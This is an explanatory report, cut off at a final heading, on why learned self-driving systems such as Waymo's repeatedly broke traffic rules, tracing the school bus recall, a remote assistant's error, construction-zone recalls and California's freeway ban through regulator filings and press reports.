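# Why learned driving systems keep breaking bright-line traffic rules

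## How a learned driving system decides, and how its faults are recalled

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a car without a human driver. These systems now carry passengers in American cities, and some have repeatedly broken traffic rules that require almost no judgment to follow. In 2025 a driverless car run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing students on one side and the still-extended stop arm on the other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recorded that no safety operator was aboard. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

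The car's first stop suggests that it had detected the bus. To find out why it then drove on, an investigator has to know how such a car turns sensor readings into motion, and which steps engineers wrote by hand and which a program learned from data.

### From sensors to motion

Engineers usually divide the work into three stages. The first, perception, turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a bus in the right lane with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it uses three kinds of sensor for this. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. A stored high-definition map supplies the permanent layout of the road, so the onboard computer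 can use its processing power for what is new or moving.

Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The driving policy is the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into what it does next, so it includes both prediction and planning.

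A fault at any of these stages can produce the same illegal act. A car will pass the bus if its perception misses the stop arm, if it detects the arm but predicts that the bus is about to pull away, or if it gets both right but plans to go anyway. When Waymo recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, it blamed a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, which had triggered an older feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses.

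In a modular system, each stage is a separate program that passes human-readable descriptions to the others. Engineers may train some of these programs on data and write others by hand. Alternatively, they can train one neural network end to end, from camera images to driving commands. During training, software compares the network's final output with the desired one, then uses a procedure called backpropagation to work backwards from the error and adjust every internal weight, including those in the layers that process the image. Such a network need not contain a readable entry for "stop arm out", which makes a fault harder to locate. However, designers can train a network as a whole and still have it produce readable outputs along the way.

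### Imitation learning and reward training

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what recorded human drivers did. The engineers collect many pairs of a situation s and the action a that the human took in it. For each s, the policy π, with adjustable parameters θ, outputs its own action π_θ(s), and a loss function L measures how far that action is from a. Training adjusts θ to make the average of L(π_θ(s), a) over the recorded pairs as small as the engineers can get it. Traffic rules affect this training through how the recorded drivers behaved.

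Reward training, which researchers call reinforcement learning, replaces the human example with a score. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and at each time step t a reward function returns a number r_t, which might be positive for progress along the route and negative for a collision. Training adjusts θ to maximise the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that surrounding cars brake or swerve in response to the policy's actions. In what Waymo calls open-loop simulation, recorded traffic does not react to the car. Traffic rules enter this process through the score or the simulator conditions that the designers choose.

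### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving without human intervention, but only within its operating limits, meaning the roads, weather and hours in which it is allowed to drive. Waymo classes its fifth-generation system as Level 4, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

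Tesla, the electric-car maker, has both supervised and driverless systems. The regulator classes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance and estimated in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that about 2.4 million cars have it. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, stated in early 2026 that its robotaxis in Austin were running with no safety driver, according to the page for his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Whether a car is supervised affects how to interpret a violation. If a supervised car runs a red light, a human had the duty and the chance to prevent it, and may also have caused it by pressing the accelerator. In a driverless car, nobody on board can prevent or cause the violation.

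Humans still help driverless cars through remote assistance, which is advice a person elsewhere gives when the car requests it. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus started moving again after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals.

### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a design centred on the Waymo Foundation Model. In the model, a "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare situations such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. By Waymo's account, then, perception, prediction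 and planning all contain learned parts.

The whole model can be trained end to end, but it also produces explicit objects, attributes and road layouts that other software can check. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then distils them into smaller "student" models that learn to reproduce the teachers' behaviour and run fast enough for use on the car.

Waymo has used both training methods. The company writes that it once relied heavily on high-quality recordings of manual driving, and that its mileage without a human driver now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. In *Waymo AI*, Gravell, an outside engineer, matches the components described in Waymo's post to the standard parts of reinforcement learning: the "Driver" is the policy, the "Simulator" is the environment, and the "Critic", a model that evaluates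 driving, supplies the reward.

Tesla describes its system as a single network. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy argued for this approach in a long post in October 2025, contrasting it with the separate perception, planning and control used by most competitors. According to Briefly, an aggregator that carried the report under the same title, Elluswamy wrote that cars face constant small dilemmas, such as whether to drive round a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy believes that training on human data gives the system values "aligned with what humans value". By this account, the system learns much of its behaviour by imitating people, but imitation may not be the only method. Blockchain.News' *Tesla AI Breakthrough*, a thin summary of a talk Elluswamy gave the same month, mentions a simulator that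 can produce data for reinforcement learning.

Waymo and Tesla stress their differences. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky, because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot "hit refresh". In a post of August 2026, Waymo rejected pure end-to-end designs as black boxes, but it also derided the older style of many small modules as "spaghetti" and favoured a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a journalist's analysis from December 2025, concluded that a foundation model trained end to end now controls Waymo's commercial fleet too. The companies' own descriptions support that conclusion as far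 as training goes. They differ in that Waymo keeps a readable intermediate output and an independent onboard check.

Waymo's two posts do not give the terms in the reward, their weights, or the share of training that came from human driving. Waymo also does not specify which software release it is describing. The software it recalled over school buses dates from August to November 2025, and the architecture post dates from December, so an outsider cannot be sure that the post describes the recalled software. In the recall filing, Waymo wrote that it had "designed" the system to include features that avoid impeding buses. That word suggests that engineers chose this behavior deliberately, but they could have either written it as code or trained a network to do it.

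It is easy to guess wrong about how a learned driving system works. For example, Gravell presumed that the onboard check on each planned trajectory was not learned, but Waymo called it "AI-based" in August 2026.

The regulator sometimes knows little more than the public. In its inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA lacked information on when Tesla had deployed a relevant update and which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its own data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged. NHTSA also redacts confidential business information from what it learns before publication, as it explains in *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Any claim that learning caused a particular violation therefore rests on the company's own account or on inference from how the car behaved.

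### From complaint to recall query

US law requires a recall when a vehicle fails a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. NHTSA's booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, defines such a defect as a problem that creates an unreasonable safety risk and that other vehicles of the same design may share. The requirement also covers faults "governed by software", according to the agency's *Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you*. Breaking a state traffic law does not by itself require a recall. NHTSA considers the danger a violation creates, and gives more weight to a pattern across a fleet than to a single violation.

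The agency's Office of Defects Investigation first screens complaints, manufacturers' reports and news stories. If it suspects a trend, it opens a **preliminary evaluation**, which it aims to finish within eight months. Investigators request data from the manufacturer and hear its views. They can then close the case, often because the manufacturer has decided on a recall. The school bus evaluation opened on 17 October 2025.

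When the office wants to look further, it upgrades the case to an **engineering analysis**, a fuller study of the problem's nature and scope that may include inspections and tests and has a target of 18 months. The office's time targets are loose. Its preliminary evaluation of Tesla's system in poor visibility opened in October 2024 and became an engineering analysis only in March 2026, 17 months later. If the evidence points to a defect, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews it, and the office sends the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency can order a recall. The manufacturer may challenge the order in a federal district court, where the agency carries the burden of proof.

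In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations because manufacturers often chose to issue a recall without one, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

However a manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety, it must file a **defect report** within five working days. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) is Part 573 of the federal transport rules, and people in the industry call the filing a "573". The report must give the number of vehicles, the estimated share with the defect, a description of the fault and its risk, a chronology of the events that led to the decision, and the remedy.

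In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its engineers identified the school bus fault in October 2025, that a safety committee approved an urgent software fix on 30 October, and that all 3,067 affected systems had the fix by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. Tanya Topka, the director of the regulator's defects office, had asked Waymo in an email whether it had made a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it.

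The **remedy** is the change a manufacturer makes to correct a recalled defect. The law allows repair, replacement or refund, and for driving software the repair is usually an update. If later reports cast doubt on whether the remedy worked or whether the recall covered enough vehicles, NHTSA can open a **recall query**, which it again aims to finish in eight months. The query may lead to a wider recall or a different remedy.

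NHTSA opened such a query into the school bus fix on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents identified in its evaluation had occurred after the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Failed repairs are not unique to learned systems. Two weeks before, the agency had opened another query about a software remedy, for Ford pickups whose rear-view camera image reportedly still froze after the update.

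### Why a recalled car may stay on the road

In this procedure, a recall means that the manufacturer has declared a defect and must provide a free remedy, not necessarily that it takes the product back. Even with a conventional car, owners can often keep driving until the repair, depending on how severe the defect is, but NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* (2026) tells them to stop at once if the notice reads "Do not drive".

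Waymo's school bus recall was even further from the everyday sense of "recall". It covered a range of software releases, and every affected car had stopped running them more than three weeks before the filing. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify and no appointments to make. Nothing in the filing supports the claim in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) that the recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road". The published form has the words "Do Not Drive Park Outside" beside the heading for consumer advisories, but these look like the labels of two tick-boxes. The same words appear in a 2026 filing over construction zones, in which Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

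As that case shows, a company can tighten the operating limits and keep the fleet working elsewhere. It can also do this before it has a permanent fix. When Waymo recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development. The interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps, which every affected vehicle had by 20 April 2026.

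## The Waymo school bus recall and the violations after it

The fault behind Waymo's recall (NHTSA 25E084) arrived with a driverless software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The first known violation followed about a week later. In *Written Testimony* (2026) to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described the company's process for catching such faults. The leads of twelve safety methods check the system against set criteria, a steering committee combines their findings, and a Safety Board of senior executives makes the decision. Peña said Waymo issues no software update without this review. If the same process applied in August 2025, the faulty release passed it.

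### The Atlanta video

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came up a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left and its crossing arm out in front. A crossing arm is a long bar that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned right briefly to avoid hitting the front corner of the bus. It swung left across the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and close to students who were getting off, then drove down the road along the bus's whole left side.

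When the agency opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, it had only this event on file, which it had learned of from a media report. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* carries an investigation by KXAN, an Austin television station. Waymo told KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. A stop arm on the left of a bus is hard to see from the right, but the car then crossed the front of the bus, where school buses also have red lights, and kept going.

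### Nineteen violations in Austin

The Atlanta video prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own footage. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin for *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. But all 519 of its buses had cameras. In a later FOX 7 Austin report, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Pickford explained that the cameras flag possible violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide whether to mail a citation to the car's owner. BusPatrol staff and district police had therefore both reviewed each Waymo case before it was counted.

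By late October the count was 12. A district lawyer wrote to Waymo on 29 October, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem at once. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". Two weeks later the district wrote again. That letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), is now in NHTSA's public file. The total had reached 19, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year, and five of them came after Waymo's reply. In one of them a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

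Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district took them to be, because any of the five cars may have been running the old software. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November, the day it wrote to the district, and was still installing it until 17 November. The 19 violations run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The dates do undermine Waymo's reassurance, which it gave before most of its fleet could have had the fix.

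Waymo told KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. This may be true even of the car that passed the student in the road, since KXAN described the student as already out of the car's lane and crossing the next one. But Texas law requires a driver to stay stopped until the bus moves off or otherwise ends the stop, so a car that goes before then breaks the law even if its path is clear and it has assessed the risk of a collision.

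Waymo declined to suspend service at school hours. Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's Tanya Topka followed up on its demand, asking the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating at those times. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it again refused to pause and said it believed the fixes it had already made were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the statement Shepardson quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025), the company made the more modest claim that the updates had "meaningfully improved" performance.

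### The cause Waymo reported

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA on 10 December, Waymo explained the fault as a chain of events:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car yields, its software checks whether it is holding up a priority vehicle. Waymo counts public buses and school buses as priority vehicles, and had designed features to keep its cars out of their way.
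3. The August release had changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software wrongly concludes that the car is impeding the bus or some other priority vehicle.
4. The software moves the car off to get out of the way, although the bus still has its lights flashing or its arm out.

Waymo wrote that the features in step 2 "had previously been present", and by its account they did no known harm around school buses until engineers changed a different part of the system, the prediction method. A review could easily have missed the problem. Making way for a bus is sensible when a city bus is pulling out from the kerb, and it conflicts with the school bus law only if the software predicts that a bus with its stop arm out is about to leave. The old method presumably seldom or never produced that prediction. The feature's own code had not changed,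 so there was nothing new in it to test, and tests of the new predictions could have shown an improvement on average. Waymo has not disclosed how the new method performed overall.

The remedy changes step 4. Waymo reported that the updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. It did not report any change to the prediction method, so an updated car might still misjudge that it is in the way, but it should no longer act on that mistake. The release also included "other enhancements" around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

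This repair gives precedence to staying stopped, but it works only if the car detects the flashing lights or the extended stop arm. If the car misses both, the new ranking never applies, and the car may pass the bus as before.

Waymo's account also leaves some of the known violations unexplained. The company knew of 12 citations that it linked to this fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. At least seven of those must fall outside Waymo's 12, because they happened earlier, Waymo attributed them to something else, or it had not matched them to the fault by the time it filed.

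The first known event in Waymo's account may be the Atlanta incident or a separate event on the same day. Waymo dates it to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but names no city. Waymo says the car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, and that it found the event through its own field monitoring. NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. If there was only one event, Waymo has given two explanations for it. It told KXAN that the signals were not visible, and it told NHTSA that its software had prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped.

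### Violations after the update

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, an Austin school bus camera recorded another Waymo car passing while students were boarding. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, described the video in a statement quoted in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. Sneed concluded that the November programming changes had not solved the problem.

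Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall the next day. The report of 10 December included no citation later than 14 November and described the remedy as complete. Waymo may have judged that the 1 December event had another cause, or may not yet have analysed it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by 12 December Austin school officials were pointing to at least three incidents since the update.

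Around the same time, the district offered Waymo its buses to practise on. Ekbatani (2026) described the session in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, based on the account of Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot, where Hafezizadeh's staff had provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The testing lasted four hours, and the staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24 violations.

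Neither side has published what the cars did in the parking lot, so it is unclear whether the software failed there too or passed and then failed on the street. A parking lot also lacks much of what surrounds a real bus stop, such as oncoming traffic and other drivers going past illegally. Peña told senators on 4 February 2026 that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", as CBS News reported in *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars before Senate*. This is more informative than the parking lot session, because Waymo would have had less reason to collect such data if it were confident that its cars could read every bus's signals. Peña added that Waymo had already made many changes to its software, and that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week.

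NHTSA's letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), required Waymo to explain when the driving system or a remote assistant may decide that a car can pass a stopped school bus. The agency also asked for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and for every relevant design change since March 2020. For each incident, it requested video, the car's planned path and the system's predictions of what other road users would do. An investigator could use these to tell whether the system had calculated that the car was blocking the bus or had never recognised the bus's signals. The answers were due on 20 January 2026.

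### A remote assistant's wrong answer

The best-documented violation of the series happened eight days before that deadline, and it does not closely match the fault that the recall addressed. The NTSB reconstructed it from video as part of its own investigation, HWY26FH007. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop.

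Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by humans.

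The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it. The car needed an answer because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, even though it had stopped in good light for a bus with strobing lights and two arms extended. Waymo had also built the system so that one person's reply could release the car, and the car did not stop on the way past, even with the extended arms in view. The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see on the screen or how long the agent had to decide. Its account also gives no indication that the software had determined that the car was impeding the bus.

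The November remedy would not have helped, because a rule that keeps a car stopped while a school bus has active signals gives no protection once a person has told the car that the signals are not active.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings, because the agency has released only a preliminary account, subject to change, and has not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo told KXAN it would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation. Another event, two days after the one on East Oltorf Street, involved a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB has published no explanation for it. In early February, Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies asking for details of their remote assistance, including how often they use it.

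### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened recall query RQ26006 into the fix. Bot Mutiny read the full opening document, and its *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as having identified "a large number of reported incidents", of which "a majority" came after 17 November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, says the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that followed it. A year after the update, the regulator was still looking for the causes and had not found that the remedy failed.

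NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can only estimate what "a majority" means. The agency has had the Austin letter since 2025 and so knew of the 19 violations up to 14 November. If it counted all of them, a majority after the remedy would mean at least 20 more incidents. School officials had publicly reported about eight by the end of January (five more in Austin and perhaps three in Atlanta). The others would have come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own monitoring. The agency may have counted differently, however. For example, its information request covered cars that pass a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend, which a district might not cite.

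Some improvement is also possible even if most incidents came after the fix. About three months passed between the August release and the end of the update, and almost a year between the update and the query, so the later period could contain more incidents even if each week had fewer.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, reports the second claim as referring to school bus citations. Bot Mutiny could not check it, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. If the claim is right, the improvement came in the spring of 2026, several months after the remedy that Waymo had described as complete. The company has not said publicly what it changed in between. The NTSB was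 still investigating when the query opened.

### Where the counts disagree

News reports give several totals for each city, and some later totals are lower than earlier ones. For Austin, WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) gave a total of "more than 20" in mid-December. For Atlanta, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) and Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) both reported six cases since May. Axios added that the district had told its drivers to make sure a Waymo car had fully stopped before they opened the doors. A month later, a spokesperson for the Atlanta schools told Education Week (2026) the total was nine.

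| District | Date of report | Violations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 20 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD |
| Austin | 13 December 2025 | more than 20 | WSMV |
| Austin | 20 January 2026 | 24 | Ekbatani |
| Austin | 9 November 2026 | 19 | Claims Journal |
| Atlanta | December 2025 | 6 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Atlanta | January 2026 | 9 | Education Week |
| Atlanta | 9 November 2026 | 6 | Claims Journal |

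The counts seem to differ mostly because they were taken at different times. The districts' totals rose through the winter, and the November 2026 story appears to repeat figures from the previous year. All 19 violations in that story happened before the remedy was complete, so none can be among the majority in the recall query that came after it. The eight Austin citations that Bot Mutiny found in NHTSA's summary are harder to reconcile. The agency listed them under "other" incidents and may have counted more Austin cases among the manufacturer's reports, which it redacted.

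The starting dates of the violation counts matter more than the totals because Waymo told NHTSA that the fault appeared only with its August release. Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, three months before that release. Austin's begins on 19 August, a day before the release and about four weeks before its broad deployment, and the Austin district has repeatedly described violations going back to the first week of school. If even one Atlanta case dates from May, June or July, either Waymo's statement is wrong or its cars were already passing school buses for some other reason. The public reports do not date the individual Atlanta cases, so it is unclear whether any of them happened before the release.

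### How many causes

The evidence establishes two distinct causes and points to a third. The best-supported explanation for the autumn 2025 violations, given in the recall report, is that a change to the prediction method triggered an older feature for making way. Waymo is the only source for this explanation, but the company was admitting a defect, gave a specific mechanism, and described a pattern that KXAN also saw in some of the Austin videos, where a car stopped briefly and drove round the bus seconds later.

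The other established cause, at least for the 12 January 2026 violation, is a remote assistant's error. The NTSB has the prompt, the reply and the video, so it is unlikely to change its account of what happened much, even if it eventually gives more weight to the prompt's design or the car's uncertainty.

The third cause is probably that the cars sometimes failed to recognise a bus's signals or recognised them too late. KXAN's reviewers saw some Waymo cars that did not stop at all. Others drove past a bus's first stop arm, braked abruptly alongside the bus and then went past the second arm. The recall report could cover some of the cars that never stopped, since it includes cars that were only slowing down, but it does not explain the abrupt braking. A car that had only just detected the stop arm would have reason to halt right beside the bus, while one trying to get out of the bus's way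 would not. Waymo's statement that the signals in Atlanta were not visible, its work on lighting patterns and the question its car sent to the agent in Michigan also suggest a recognition problem. Neither Waymo nor a federal agency has confirmed this, and the 1 December violation could equally have happened because the November remedy did not fully work.

Little evidence so far suggests that Waymo's cars learned to pass school buses by copying people who do. Human drivers do provide many examples, since Austin's school district police mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations between August and late November 2025, almost all of them to people. But Waymo traced the recalled fault to a feature it had designed on purpose, and the January error came from a person in Michigan. Learning may have contributed through the new prediction method, because Waymo now describes its prediction as learned.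 If so, the software misjudged what the bus driver intended, and a designed feature turned that mistake into a violation.

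## Recalls over closed lanes, police signals, red lights and stop signs

In its school bus filing, Waymo traced the fault step by step, from the car's first stop to its mistaken departure. But for the later recalls Waymo reported in May and June 2026, the "Description of the cause" section of NHTSA's recall form is blank. Readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect, the chronology and the remedy. The remedy is often the best clue. If a company changes how its software recognises construction zones, it presumably found that the software was failing to recognise them.

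### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed two groups of events, which the company listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the first group, in Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, a phrase that suggests better advance information about closures more than a change to the driving policy.

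On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These faults need different fixes. Better detection would help a car that fails to recognise the zone, but detection alone would not change what a car does when it recognises the zone and drives in to get away from something else. That second car needs a different ranking of dangers.

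Waymo did not name the other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled that it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account would fit either a car avoiding merging traffic or one that could not interpret the lanes.

The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so an arrangement of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. The five Phoenix entries on one day and the seven Bay Area entries on another may therefore be two repeated failures rather than twelve separate ones.

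Waymo filed the recall before it had a fix. The version of 17 June that NHTSA published describes the remedy as little more than software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended version of 2 July, the updated software recognises freeway construction zones better, "more appropriately" ranks them over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo therefore addressed both of the faults it had linked with "and/or", recognition and ranking, which suggests that it had found evidence of each. Slowing down is a useful backup because it can reduce the danger after the car has entered a zone by mistake.

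The July version also mentions a better response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered one. These changes may be a response to an incident in May, when a Waymo carrying a San Francisco couple sped through a construction zone while police chased it (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

Someone who reads only one version of a filing can get the dates wrong as well as the remedy. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June, and NHTSA dated Waymo's report to 12 June in its acknowledgement letter, within the five working days the law allows. The earliest published form is dated 17 June, which would have missed the deadline.

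The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the last one received the update on 29 June. Waymo did not say whether it kept cars without the update off the freeways during those four days.

### The October entries and California's freeway ban

The next closed-lane events Waymo reported began on 1 October, 14 weeks after the return. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo listed eight events by 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. These events led to a new recall, 26E086.

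Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, between the eighth event and the last three. Wilkins quotes the filing's description of the update's purpose, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". This sounds like an attempt to keep cars away from closures rather than improve how they handle them. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from freeways. It made the order public six days later. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited two recent incidents in the Bay Area. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol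 vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The DMV based its case on repeated incidents. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told reporters for KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. A state regulator that controls a permit can act on that alone, without finding out whether the cars failed to recognise the cones or gave them too low a priority.

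Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped its driverless freeway service everywhere, including the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable.

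Press accounts disagree about when the three Burlingame cars drove into closed lanes. Potter gives 5 November. KQED, reporting on 17 November, put the incident in the previous week, which fits the three entries that Waymo dated to 9 November. The date matters for judging the 6 November update, because cars that went in on the 5th cannot have had it. Whichever date is right for Burlingame, Waymo's list shows that three cars somewhere drove into closed lanes after the update.

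Wilkins gives the cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". Wilkins credits the quotation to the DMV, but the accompanying link leads to Waymo's recall filing, which is the more likely source. The quotation does not include the hazard ranking that Waymo blamed in June. Perhaps the summer update fixed the ranking but not the recognition problem. As with the school bus remedy, better ranking does not help if the car fails to recognise the hazard. However, "failing to avoid" could also cover other faults, such as recognising the closure too late to stay out.

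The Interstate 280 incident is harder to classify. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Officers do this to open a gap in which others can clear debris or a crash. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by, until the police blocked that too. The car may well have detected the patrol vehicle, since it steered round it, but it apparently did not recognise the officer's manoeuvre as an order to stay behind. Hogan found a traffic break confusing on first encountering one, but hung back anyway.

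### An officer out of sight

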